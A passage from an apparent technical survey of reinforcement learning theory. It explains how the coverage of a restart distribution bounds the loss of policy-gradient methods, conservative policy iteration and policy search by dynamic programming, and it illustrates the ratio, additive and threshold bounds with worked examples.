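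Softmax policies need an extra step, because the gradient for an action with a large advantage can be almost zero if the policy rarely takes that action. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues add the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{|S||A|}\sum_{s,a}\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which falls steeply as any probability approaches zero. They show that where the gradient of the penalised objective is small enough, every action with a positive advantage has a probability of at least $1/(2|A|)$, and the gap is at most $2\lambda D/(1-\gamma)$. To reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, they set $\lambda=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2D)$, which is about 0.00006 for the one per cent restart. Setting $\lambda$ this way requires knowing $D$, or at least an upper bound on it, before training begins.

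### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford obtained a guarantee of the same form in 2002, for an algorithm that takes no gradient steps in the usual sense. They wanted to fix a weakness in policy iteration, which computes the current policy's action values and then switches to the best-looking action in every state at once. The switch improves any policy that isn't already optimal if the values are exact, but if the estimates can be wrong by $e$ in some state, it can lower the value by as much as $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$.

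Kakade and Langford's algorithm mixes the current policy $\pi$ with a proposed policy $\pi'$, following $\pi'$ with a small probability $\alpha$ at each step and $\pi$ otherwise. Its progress depends on the *policy advantage* $\mathbb A$, the average advantage of the actions that $\pi'$ takes in states drawn from $d^\pi_\mu$. Mixing also changes which states the agent visits, but this affects the value only to order $\alpha^2$. With their scaling, under which no value exceeds 1, choosing $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\mathbb A/4$ guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb A^2/8$ in $V^\pi(\mu)$.

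The full algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, repeats four steps with a tolerance $\tau$:

1. Find a policy $\pi'$ whose policy advantage is within $\tau$ of the largest possible.
2. Estimate that advantage to within $\tau/3$, using runs that start from $\mu$.
3. If the estimate is below $2\tau/3$, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise mix $\pi'$ into the current policy and go back to step 1.

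Every update raises the value by at least $\tau^2/72$, and the value can't exceed 1, so the algorithm stops after at most $72/\tau^2$ updates. With high probability the policy it returns has no policy advantage of $2\tau$ or more available. The largest policy advantage is the same sum, up to scale, as $G(\pi)$ in the gradient domination lemma, so the stopping rule is a test for near-stationarity. Kakade and Langford turn it into a bound on the gap in the same way:

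$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{2\tau}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}\;\le\;\frac{2\tau D}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The limit of $72/\tau^2$ updates does not contain the number of states or $\mu$, but it depends on coverage once the gap is fixed, because $\tau$ then has to be proportional to $1/D$. In the two-state example, a gap of 0.1 is 0.01 on the scaled values. With a one per cent restart weight, this gap requires $\tau = 5.6\times10^{-7}$ and up to $2.3\times10^{14}$ updates. With an even split, it requires $\tau = 2.8\times10^{-5}$ and up to $9.3\times10^{10}$ updates. These counts are close to those for projected gradient ascent.

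Conservative policy iteration tolerates error because the proposed policy needs to be good only on average over the states that $\pi$ visits from $\mu$. Kakade and Langford note that a regression that fits the advantages with an average error of $\tau/2$ is enough, and supervised learning can control average error. Scherrer and Geist later showed that the algorithm amounts to gradient ascent in the space of policies. They also showed that its final guarantee holds for any method that reaches a near-stationary point, provided that mixtures of permitted policies are also permitted.

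### Why some algorithms need a larger ratio

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares several algorithms that all use an approximately greedy step, which switches to actions that are nearly the best under the current values, with an average error of at most $\tau$. The algorithms' guarantees differ mainly in which policies' state distributions are compared with $\mu$.

Approximate policy iteration switches fully to a new policy at each iteration. An error in one switch affects the new policy's value, and so spreads along the states that policy visits. In later comparisons with the optimal policy, the error spreads further, along the states the optimal policy visits. The final loss therefore depends on how much weight $\mu$ gives to states reached by a mixture of optimal and arbitrary behaviour. The bound has to allow for all possible policies because we don't know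 in advance which ones will come up.

Policy search by dynamic programming avoids this by keeping every old policy. It builds a plan backwards, so the newest policy chooses the first action, the one before it chooses the second, and so on. The newest policy only has to be greedy with respect to the value of the rest of the plan. If $e_k$ is the error of the $k$-th greedy step at each state, then the loss after $k$ steps is at most $e_k$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected loss after $k-1$ steps at the next state, where the next state is reached *under the optimal policy*. Applying this bound repeatedly averages every error only over states that the optimal policy visits, so the ratio of $d^*$ to $\mu$ is enough to bound the total loss.

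| Algorithm | Whose states $\mu$ must cover | Iterations, up to constants | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate policy iteration | all policies' | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac1\tau$ | 1 |
| Conservative policy iteration | the optimal policy's | $1/\tau^2$ | one per iteration |
| Policy search by dynamic programming | the optimal policy's | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac1\tau$ | one per iteration |
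| Non-stationary policy iteration, period $m$ | the optimal policy's, plus a term for all policies that shrinks like $\gamma^m$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac1\tau$ | $m$ |

The loss of conservative policy iteration is of order $D\tau/(1-\gamma)^2$, and policy search by dynamic programming has the same bound with an extra factor of $\log(1/\tau)$. Both algorithms need extra memory. The last algorithm in the table is a compromise that loops over its $m$ most recent policies.

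Scherrer also ran the algorithms on about 800 small random problems with 50 to 200 states, using a uniform $\mu$. Approximate policy iteration was the worst on average and the most variable, and policy search by dynamic programming was the best overall. The differences tended to vanish when each action could lead to ten different states instead of one or two. This fits the theory, because random transitions spread every policy over many states and bring the different ratios closer together. The original conservative policy iteration was too slow to include, taking several million iterations to stop on a sample problem with 100 states. Scherrer replaced its cautious step size with a line search, which usually converged in fewer than ten iterations. The guarantee has the same ratio with the line search, but the iteration count in the theorem is a poor guide to the number needed in practice.

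### Ordering the ratios

A *concentrability coefficient* is a largest ratio taken over all the policies in question. To define one of Scherrer's versions, let $c(i)$ be the smallest number such that, whichever $i$ policies the agent plays one after another from $\rho$, its probability of then being in any state $s$ is at most $c(i)\,\mu(s)$. Then

$$C=(1-\gamma)\sum_{i=0}^\infty\gamma^i c(i).$$

The optimal policy is one of the policies that $c(i)$ allows for, so $D\le C$. The coefficient in the usual bound for approximate policy iteration has a double sum instead of a single sum. Scherrer and Geist show that $D$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that coefficient.

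Their example shows how far apart the two kinds of ratio can be. In the first of $N$ states, an agent has $N$ actions, and action $a$ always leads to state $a$. For each state $a$, the policy that picks action $a$ reaches it with probability 1, so $1\le c(1)\mu(a)$. Summing over the $N$ states gives $N\le c(1)$ for every choice of $\mu$, because the weights of $\mu$ sum to 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, the agent's first action can take it to any of them, it stays there afterwards, and $\gamma=0.9$. Then $c(i)$ is at least 1,000 at every step after the start, so $C$ is at least 900 for any $\mu$. If the best action is to go to state 7, a uniform $\mu$ gives $D=900$, while $\mu=d^*$ gives $D=1$.

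A moderate concentrability coefficient is therefore a condition on the environment. Transitions have to be random enough that no sequence of actions can steer the agent reliably into a state that $\mu$ rarely samples. Games, mazes and most software break this condition, since their transitions are largely deterministic. A moderate $D$ imposes no condition on the transitions. Some suitable $\mu$ always exists, namely $d^*$ itself, although finding it may be as hard as solving the problem. (With finitely many states and a $\mu$ that covers all of them, both coefficients are finite, so what matters is whether they stay moderate as the problem grows.)

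A still smaller ratio is enough in some problems. Bhandari and Russo, in *Global Optimality of PG methods*, use an *effective concentrability coefficient* $\kappa$, for the case where the training and evaluation distributions are the same. In the notation above, it satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\big(V^*(\mu)-V^\pi(\mu)\big)\le\kappa\,\varepsilon_\mu$$

for the policies under consideration. The proof of the gradient domination lemma shows that $D$ always satisfies this inequality, so the smallest suitable $\kappa$ is at most $D$. It can be much smaller, because it ignores states where no decision matters. Suppose that "good" were the only action at $U$ and that one episode in a million started there. $D$ would be about 900,000, but there would be nothing to learn at $U$, and $\kappa$ would be 0.1.

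The choice of ratio also affects how many samples a guarantee needs. *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2022) bounds the gap for a class of policies that need not include every policy, up to an error that depends on how complete the class is. If the learner can restart from a $\mu$ with finite $D$, conservative policy iteration needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples, and the paper's version, which reuses samples from earlier updates, needs $D^3/\varepsilon^3$ episodes. If instead every mixture of policies in the class covers $d^*$ from the real start, $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, with no restarts. This second assumption is much stronger, and it fails in the two-state example if the class contains the policy that always stays at $s_0$.

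### Choosing a restart distribution without knowing $d^*$

Kakade and Langford suggest choosing $\mu$ from prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go, and Scherrer and Geist think a domain expert should often be able to supply it. Rough knowledge can be enough, since $D$ is only 2 when $\mu$ gives every relevant state half the probability that $d^*$ gives it.

Restart states can also come from a controller that already works tolerably. Scherrer and Geist's theorem holds for comparison with any policy, so a learner that restarts from the states a known controller visits is guaranteed at least that controller's value, up to the usual errors. The controller need not act well to provide good coverage. In the two-state example, a controller that plays "go" a tenth of the time at $s_0$ and always "bad" at $U$ earns 0.47, less than the policy that never leaves $s_0$. But it spends 0.47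 of its time at $U$, and restarting from the states it visits gives $D=1.9$ against the optimal policy.

Scherrer and Geist also propose an iterative scheme that optimises from some $\mu$, records which states the resulting policy visits, and uses those visits as the next $\mu$. They leave its guarantees for future work, but the example suggests that the scheme can get stuck. If the first policy never leaves $s_0$, the next $\mu$ covers only $s_0$, and the scheme repeats without ever sampling $U$.

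Kakade and Langford consider restarting from $(1-\beta)\mu+\beta\rho$, which mixes in some episodes from the real start distribution $\rho$. Training can then also improve the policy where it will be used from the start. The mixture raises $D$ by at most a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$, or about 11 per cent for $\beta=0.1$.

With no prior knowledge, the natural choice is a uniform $\mu$. As Xiao notes, $D$ is then at most $|S|$. It comes close to that limit when the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in one state, as in the example with 1,000 states. Since the bound for projected gradient ascent also contains a factor of $|S|$, a uniform $\mu$ can make the bound grow with the cube of the number of states. A problem whose state consists of twenty yes-or-no features has about a million states, which gives a cube of about $10^{18}$. A countably infinite set of states has no uniform distribution.

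A $\mu$ built from prior knowledge avoids that drawback but can leave out a state that the optimal policy visits. $D$ is then infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, even if the optimal policy spends only a thousandth of its time in that state.

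## How much value can be lost on states that are not sampled?

If sampling misses a state where the optimal policy spends only a thousandth of its discounted time ($d^*(s)=0.001$), the ratio of the optimal policy's state distribution to the sampling distribution is infinite, but little value is lost if training has left no positive advantage at any other state. By the performance difference lemma, each state adds at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^*(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a)$ to the gap between the optimal policy's value and the learned policy's, and no advantage exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards lie in $[0,1]$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the missed state can reduce the value by at most $10\times0.001\times10=0.1$, where the highest possible value is 10.

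The same argument works for any set $U$ of states to which $\mu$ gives no weight. The optimal policy's share of time there, $d^*(U)$, is the *unexplored mass*. If no positive advantage remains at the sampled states, then

$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{d^*(U)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Dividing this by the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, gives $d^*(U)/(1-\gamma)$. With an unexplored mass of 0.001, the loss can therefore be 1% of the maximum when $\gamma=0.9$, 10% when $\gamma=0.99$, and all of it when $\gamma=0.999$.

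### A loss close to the bound

Losses can be nearly this large. Suppose the agent starts at $s_0$, where its action makes no difference. With probability 0.8 it moves to a state $G$, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and with probability 0.2 it moves to $U$. At $U$, one action leads to $G$ and the other to a state where the reward is always 0. The rewards at $s_0$ and $U$ are also 0.

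The agent can be in $U$ only at step 1, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the unexplored mass is $0.1\times0.9\times0.2=0.018$. The optimal value is $0.8\times9+0.2\times8.1=8.82$. A policy that takes the wrong action at $U$ gets 7.2, so it loses 1.62. The bound on this loss is $0.018/0.01=1.8$, which is slightly higher because it allows for an advantage of 10 at $U$. The actual advantage is 9, because the wrong action loses reward only from the next step on.

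Without data from $U$, a learner cannot tell which of the two actions is right there. Swapping the actions' effects at $U$ changes which one is right but leaves the data the same. A learner that picks each action with probability 1/2 at $U$ loses 0.81 in value in both versions, and a learner that uses any other probabilities loses more in one of them.

This reasoning applies to methods that improve the policy only at states drawn from $\mu$. Policy gradient methods and conservative policy iteration also use the states that the policy visits after a restart. If half the episodes start at $s_0$ and half at $G$, every policy spends a 0.009 share of its time at $U$, and the ratio of $d^*$ to that share is only 2. These methods would find the right action. But they could still lose value if reaching $U$ required an action that the current policy avoids, such as "go" in the two-state example.

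### Planning backwards from the last step

Policy search by dynamic programming, the method that performed best on average in Scherrer's experiments, learns only at states drawn from given distributions. In *Policy search by dynamic programming*, Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues (2003) consider tasks with a fixed number of steps $T$. Each state gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the value of a plan is its expected total reward divided by $T$, so values also lie between 0 and 1.

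The learner has a class $\Pi$ of rules, each of which assigns an action to every state. It also has a *base distribution* $\mu_t$ for each step $t$, which is a rough guess at where a good policy would be at that step. The output is a plan $\pi_0,\dots,\pi_{T-1}$ with one rule for each step. The algorithm builds it backwards:

1. At the last step, $T-1$, choose the rule in $\Pi$ with the highest average value over states drawn from $\mu_{T-1}$.
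2. Go back one step to $T-2$. For each candidate rule, consider using it once, from states drawn from $\mu_{T-2}$, and then following the rule already chosen for step $T-1$. Keep the candidate with the highest average value.
3. Repeat for each earlier step down to step 0, leaving the later rules unchanged.

The algorithm stops after $T$ choices. The choice for an early step can't make the choice for a later step worse, because the value of acting at step $t$ depends only on the rules for later steps, which the algorithm has already fixed.

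*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) shows how to make each choice from samples. The learner draws a state from $\mu_t$, takes an action uniformly at random, and follows the later rules to the end. It multiplies the return by the number of actions and credits the result to every rule that would have taken that action in that state. All other rules get zero for that run. A rule's average credit is an unbiased estimate of its value, so one batch of runs evaluates the whole class. For a finite class, the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules and doesn't depend on the number of states.

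With two actions, the choice becomes a classification problem. Bagnell and colleagues estimate the return of both actions from each sampled state, label the state with the better action and weight it by the difference between the two returns. They then fit a classifier to the weighted labels. Alternatively, the learner can fit the action values by regression and act greedily. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) uses this regression form of the method as a subroutine to reduce policy optimisation for a given reward to a series of regression problems.

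### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose that each chosen rule comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule in $\Pi$, on average over states drawn from $\mu_t$. Let the reference be any plan made up of rules from $\Pi$, and let $P_t(s)$ be the probability that it is in state $s$ at step $t$. Theorem 1 of Bagnell and colleagues bounds the loss of the learned plan $\pi$ against the reference:

$$V_{\text{ref}}(s_0)-V_\pi(s_0)\;\le\;T\varepsilon+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_s\big|\mu_t(s)-P_t(s)\big|.$$

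The inner sum is the L1 distance between the two distributions at step $t$. It ranges from 0, when they are equal, to 2, when they share no states. In the paper, the second term is $T$ times the average L1 distance. Since this term contains no ratio, the bound is finite whichever states the base distributions miss.

The proof uses plans that switch from one policy to the other. For each $k$ from 0 to $T$, consider the plan that follows the reference for the first $k$ steps and $\pi$ after that. The plan with $k=0$ is $\pi$ itself, and the plan with $k=T$ is the reference. The loss is therefore the sum of the $T$ differences between neighbouring plans. The plans with $k=t$ and $k=t+1$ both follow the reference up to step $t$, so both arrive in a state drawn from $P_t$. They also follow the same rules after step $t$, and so can differ only in the action at that step. Writing $g_t(s)$ for the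 difference in value that this one action makes,

$$V_{\text{ref}}(s_0)-V_\pi(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_t}\big[g_t(s)\big].$$

This is the performance difference lemma for a fixed number of steps. The reference's rule for step $t$ is in $\Pi$, so it was one of the algorithm's candidates, and the average of $g_t$ over $\mu_t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. Since $g_t$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, averaging over $P_t$ instead of $\mu_t$ changes the result by at most the L1 distance between the two distributions. Summing over the $T$ steps gives the theorem.

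Suppose $T=20$ and, at every step, the reference has a 1% chance of being in states that the base distribution misses, with the two distributions otherwise as close as possible. The L1 distance at each step is 0.02, so the penalty for missing states is $20\times0.02=0.4$, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. With fifty steps the penalty would be 1, and the guarantee would rule out no loss.

We can tighten the bound because an action at step $t$ affects only the rewards of the $T-t-1$ steps after it. So $g_t$ is at most $(T-t-1)/T$, and the bound for twenty steps falls from 0.4 to 0.19.

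### Why a missing one per cent counts as two

A base distribution must sum to 1, so if it gives no weight to states where the reference spends one per cent of its time, it must give one per cent too much to others. The L1 distance counts both the missing weight and the excess. The excess can do as much harm as the missing weight, as in a task with a thousand steps and a class of only two rules, A and B. At step 1 the agent is in state $x$, $y$ or $z$, and its action there decides whether it earns 1 or 0 at every later step. The table gives the probability that it earns the reward under each rule.

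| State | Reference's probability of being there | Base distribution | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $y$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| $z$ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

Over the base distribution, A scores $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$ and B scores 0.01, so the algorithm chooses B. From the real start, B earns nothing and A earns $0.01+0.0099=0.0199$. If the base distributions match the reference at all other steps, the theorem's mismatch term is 0.02, and the actual loss is nearly that large. About half of the loss comes from $x$, which the learner never sampled. The other half comes from $z$, which it sampled correctly, because B's success at $y$ outweighed A's small advantage at $z$, even though the agent never visits $y$ from the real start.

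A learner that could choose an action separately for each state would avoid the second half, because it would use A's action at $z$ and B's at $y$, and could go wrong only at $x$. In general, counting the states where $P_t$ exceeds $\mu_t$ is enough if the class is policy complete, meaning that improving any policy in the class at each state gives a policy that is also in the class. We can then compare each chosen rule with the best action at each state rather than the reference's action. As in the gradient domination lemma, that difference is never negative, so extra weight in $\mu_t$ can't hide a loss elsewhere. Li uses the same fact to replace one state distribution with another in a modern proof of the algorithm's guarantee.

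The resulting charge is half the L1 distance, or 0.2 in the twenty-step example. The discounted charge $d^*(U)/(1-\gamma)^2$ also counts only one side, because its derivation used the largest advantage at each state. (What happens to the algorithm when the class isn't policy complete is a larger question than this charge.)

Bagnell and colleagues state that the dependence on the L1 distance is tight in the worst case, and credit the result to Kakade's thesis. Kakade proves the bound in chapter 6 and remarks that there are few sharper results for learners that train under one distribution and face another. The example with rules A and B shows that the bound cannot use a smaller multiple of the distance for restricted classes, because the loss approaches the bound as the mismatch shrinks and the task gets longer.

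### Counting runs instead of steps

When the same runs stay in unsampled states for many steps, the theorem counts them again at every step. Suppose one per cent of the reference's runs start in unsampled states and stay there for all twenty steps. The theorem still allows for a loss of 0.4, but the actual loss can't exceed 0.01 if the learned plan takes the best available action at every sampled state, because the other 99 per cent of runs lose nothing.

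We get this sharper result by stopping the proof above when the reference first enters an unsampled state. Before that point, the reference never takes a better action than the learned plan's, so each $g_t$ is zero or negative. From that point on, the values of the two plans differ by at most 1. The total loss is therefore at most the probability that the reference ever enters an unsampled state.

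The visits to unsampled states might instead be spread across runs, so that at each step the agent has a one per cent chance of being in one, regardless of what happened before. The probability of entering at least one is then $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 0.18. If the learned plan takes a wrong action there that loses all later reward, the average loss is about 0.09. The bound allows for a loss of 0.4 in both cases, but the true loss differs between them by a factor of at least nine.

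Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, also counts the loss from poor coverage once per episode, but for an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment instead of searching directly for a policy. The training data come from another policy, and coverage concerns whole histories rather than single states. Suwandi bounds the error in a policy's predicted value by the probability that the policy enters a poorly covered branch, plus a term for the model's average prediction error on the training data.

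A one-step example shows that the term for poorly covered branches can't be dropped. The data contain only a safe action with reward 0, which the model predicts perfectly. The policy takes a second action with probability $q$. The true reward for this action is 1, but the model predicts 0. The average prediction error on the training data is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the error in the policy's value is exactly $q$.

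### Choosing the base distributions

Bagnell and colleagues tested the algorithm on three small mazes in which the robot sees only which neighbouring directions are open, so cells that look alike get the same action at any given step. The score is the total number of steps to the goal from all starting cells, so lower is better. The first run used a uniform base distribution. They then repeated the algorithm several times, each time using the states visited by the latest plan as the new base distributions.

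| Maze | Uniform base distribution | After refining it | Best single fixed rule | Best possible with unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 21 | 21 | never reaches the goal from some cells | 18 |
| McCallum's | 55 | 48 | never reaches the goal from some cells | 39 |
| Sutton's | 412 | 412 | 416 | at least 408 |

In the hallway, a single deterministic rule fails because all the middle cells look the same and the goal lies between the two ends. Under the algorithm's plan, the agent goes right until the left half is clear and then goes left.

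Bagnell and colleagues note that refining the base distributions this way never makes the plan worse. This follows from the theorem with the old plan as the reference. The old plan's state distributions are the new base distributions, so the penalty for mismatch is zero, and with exact choices the new plan does at least as well as the old one.

Refinement improved the score in McCallum's maze from 55 to 48 by changing how much each cell counted when several cells had to share an action. It found no new states, because the uniform distribution already covered every cell. Like Scherrer and Geist's iterative scheme, refinement can still get stuck when the current plan never visits a useful state. The remaining difference between 48 and 39 is hard to interpret, because 39 is the score for a robot that can remember everything it has seen, while the algorithm's plans use only the current view and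 the step number.

The algorithm was also tested on a simulated robot that swings along a bar by its two legs. The base distributions came from runs of an existing controller, and the new policy's cost per step was 31 per cent lower than that controller's. In another test, the algorithm balanced two poles on a moving cart for 2,000 steps, using 5,000 samples per step. The base distribution was a normal distribution centred on zero for each of the six state variables.

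The theorem can't explain this success. With $T=2000$, the penalty stays below 1 only if the average L1 distance is below 0.0005, and a broad bell curve is very unlikely to be that close to the distribution of states a good controller visits. Kakade warns in his thesis that the bound can be very loose in practice, as the corresponding bounds in supervised learning are when the training and test data come from different distributions.

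### When a ratio is better than a charge

Ratios work better when the base distribution is broad. Suppose that the reference is always in one particular state out of 1,000 and that $\mu_t$ is uniform. The L1 distance is then 1.998 at every step, close to the maximum of 2, so the additive bound is useless however many samples the learner collects. The ratio is 1,000, but it multiplies the learner's error, which more data can reduce. If the class is policy complete and the error is one in a million at each of twenty steps, the loss is at most $20\times1000\times10^{-6}=0.02$.

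Later statements of the guarantee take this form. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, the number of samples is polynomial in the concentrability coefficient, the number of steps, the number of actions, $1/\varepsilon$ and the logarithms of the policy class size and $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The theorem assumes policy completeness, which Bagnell and colleagues' additive bound doesn't require.

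If the base distribution $\mu$ has the right proportions but misses one per cent of the reference's states, the ratio is infinite, while the additive term is 0.2 for twenty steps under policy completeness. Further sampling from $\mu$ does not reduce that term. A distribution chosen from partial knowledge will usually put too little weight on many useful states and none on a few, so it needs a bound that uses a ratio for some states and an additive term for the rest.

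## What do bounds show when they may choose which states to count?

The performance difference lemma gives a bound of this mixed kind in a few lines. Write $g(s)=\max_a A^\pi(s,a)$ for the largest advantage still available at state $s$ under the learned policy $\pi$. It lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and its average over $\mu$ is the remaining advantage $\varepsilon_\mu$. As in the proof of gradient domination,

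$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\,g(s).$$

Choose any set of states $K$, which we call the *covered subset*, and let $C_K$ be the largest ratio $d^*(s)/\mu(s)$ in it. Inside $K$, $d^*(s)$ is at most $C_K\,\mu(s)$, so these states add at most $C_K\,\varepsilon_\mu$ to the sum. At every other state, replace $g(s)$ by its ceiling of $1/(1-\gamma)$. This gives

$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[C_K\,\varepsilon_\mu+\frac{d^*(\text{outside }K)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

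If $K$ contains every state, $C_K$ is the mismatch coefficient $D$, and the bound reduces to the pure ratio bound $D\,\varepsilon_\mu/(1-\gamma)$. If $K$ contains the states with positive weight under $\mu$, and $\varepsilon_\mu$ is zero, only the term for the unexplored mass remains.

$K$ appears only in the analysis and doesn't affect training. The inequality holds for every $K$ at once, so it holds for the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. The bound is adaptive in the sense that we don't have to decide before training how rare a state must be to be left out.

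The same split works for the gradient domination lemma of Agarwal and colleagues. With $G(\pi)$ again standing for the best first-order rate of improvement,

$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\max_{s\in K}\frac{d^*(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}\;G(\pi)+\frac{d^*(\text{outside }K)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A nearly stationary policy is therefore nearly optimal, up to an error term for the states outside $K$, even if the ratio over all states is infinite. Convergence theorems usually assume that this ratio is finite. *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025) studies methods that penalise each new policy for its distance from the previous one. Its main assumption is a form of gradient domination, which implicitly includes a bounded mismatch coefficient, and the paper leaves open whether any other algorithm can do without it.

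### Two rare states out of four

Suppose a designer knows roughly which states a good policy visits and sets the restart distribution to match, but gives two of the useful states too little weight.

| State | Optimal policy's share of time, $d^*$ | Restart weight, $\mu$ | Ratio $d^*/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.68999 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |

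Let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose training has brought $\varepsilon_\mu$ down to 0.001. Counting all four states gives $10\times1000\times0.001=10$. No value exceeds 10, so this guarantees nothing, and the cause is a state where the optimal policy spends one per cent of its time. Leaving out state 4 gives

$$10\times\big(9\times0.001+0.01\times10\big)=1.09.$$

The three states in $K$ contribute 0.09 of this, and state 4 contributes 1.0. If we also leave out state 3, the bound goes back up to 10.01, because the optimal policy spends so much time there.

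Which set is best depends on how far training has got. The table gives the bound for each choice of $K$.

| $\varepsilon_\mu$ | All four states | States 1 to 3 | States 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.90 | 10.10 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1.09 | 10.01 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 10.00 |
| 0.00001 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Counting the full set gives the best bound once $\varepsilon_\mu$ is below about 0.0001, and from there the bound falls in proportion to $\varepsilon_\mu$. Just before that point, more training improves the best bound only slightly, from 1.09 to 1.00 as $\varepsilon_\mu$ falls from 0.001 to 0.0001.

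Changing the restart distribution does much more. If the designer moves 0.001 of the weight from state 1 to state 4, the largest ratio drops to about 10, and a policy trained to the same remaining advantage of 0.001 is within 0.1 of the optimum. If state 4 has no weight, the ratio for the full set is infinite. The best remaining choice is then states 1 to 3, and the bound never falls below 1.0, however long training continues.

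### Only thresholds matter

Four states have sixteen subsets, and a thousand states have far too many to list, but we only have to compare a few of them. Take any $K$ and add every state whose ratio is no larger than $C_K$. The largest ratio in the set stays the same, and the optimal policy's time outside the set can only fall, so the bound gets no worse. The best set therefore always has the form

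$$K_c=\{s:\ d^*(s)\le c\,\mu(s)\}$$

for some threshold $c$. In the example, the set of states 1, 3 and 4 cannot beat the full set, because its largest ratio is already 1,000 and state 2 would come in for free. Sorting the states by their ratios and adding them one at a time gives at most $|S|+1$ candidates, including the empty set.

### The exact worst case

The subset bound is slightly loose. It sets $g$ to its upper limit at every state outside $K$, which uses up some of the remaining advantage if $\mu$ gives those states any weight, but it then treats all of $\varepsilon_\mu$ as still available to the states inside $K$.

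To find how much loss this allows, we can maximise $\sum_s d^*(s)g(s)$ over functions $g$ that stay between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ and average $\varepsilon_\mu$ under $\mu$. This is a fractional knapsack problem. Raising $g(s)$ by one unit adds $\mu(s)$ to the average and $d^*(s)$ to the sum, so we raise $g$ to its upper limit one state at a time, in descending order of $d^*(s)/\mu(s)$, until the average reaches $\varepsilon_\mu$. States that $\mu$ misses don't affect the average, so $g$ always takes its upper limit there.

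In the example with $\varepsilon_\mu=0.001$, filling state 4 uses $0.00001\times10=0.0001$ of the budget and adds 0.1. The remaining 0.0009 goes to state 3, where each unit of budget adds 9, so it adds 0.0081. The total is 0.1081, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives 1.081. The subset bound of 1.09 is less than one per cent too high.

There is also a formula. For any number $c\ge0$, subtract and add $c\,\mu(s)$ in each term of the sum:

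$$\sum_s d^*(s)g(s)=c\,\varepsilon_\mu+\sum_s\big(d^*(s)-c\,\mu(s)\big)g(s)\;\le\;c\,\varepsilon_\mu+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(d^*(s)-c\,\mu(s)\big)_+,$$

where $x_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Since this holds for every $c$,

$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{c\ge0}\left[c\,\varepsilon_\mu+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(d^*(s)-c\,\mu(s)\big)_+\right].$$

The minimum equals the knapsack solution. When $c$ is the ratio $d^*(s)/\mu(s)$ at the state where the budget runs out, the knapsack plan has $g$ at its ceiling wherever $d^*(s)>c\,\mu(s)$ and at zero wherever $d^*(s)<c\,\mu(s)$, so the inequality above holds with equality. The result is exact given only $d^*$, $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_\mu$. In a particular environment, the transitions also constrain how the advantages at different states relate to each other, so the true gap may always be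 smaller than the bound.

Two values of $c$ give earlier bounds. With $c=D$, no state has any excess, so the formula reduces to the pure ratio bound. With $c=1$, the excesses sum to the total variation distance between $d^*$ and $\mu$, which is half their L1 distance. The total variation distance is also the additive term in the guarantee for policy search by dynamic programming under policy completeness, translated to discounted time. In the example this distance is 0.09 and the $c=1$ bound is 9.0, barely better than the vacuous 10. Both bounds are poor here because the best threshold is $c=9$, far from both 1 and $D$.

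The subset bound is never more than twice the exact worst case. Let $c$ again be the ratio at which the knapsack budget runs out, and let $K$ contain all states with a ratio of at most $c$. The knapsack plan fills every state outside $K$, so its total is at least the charge $d^*(\text{outside }K)/(1-\gamma)$. It uses the whole budget on states with a ratio of at least $c$, so its total is also at least $c\,\varepsilon_\mu$. The subset bound adds these two quantities, and neither is larger than the exact worst case.

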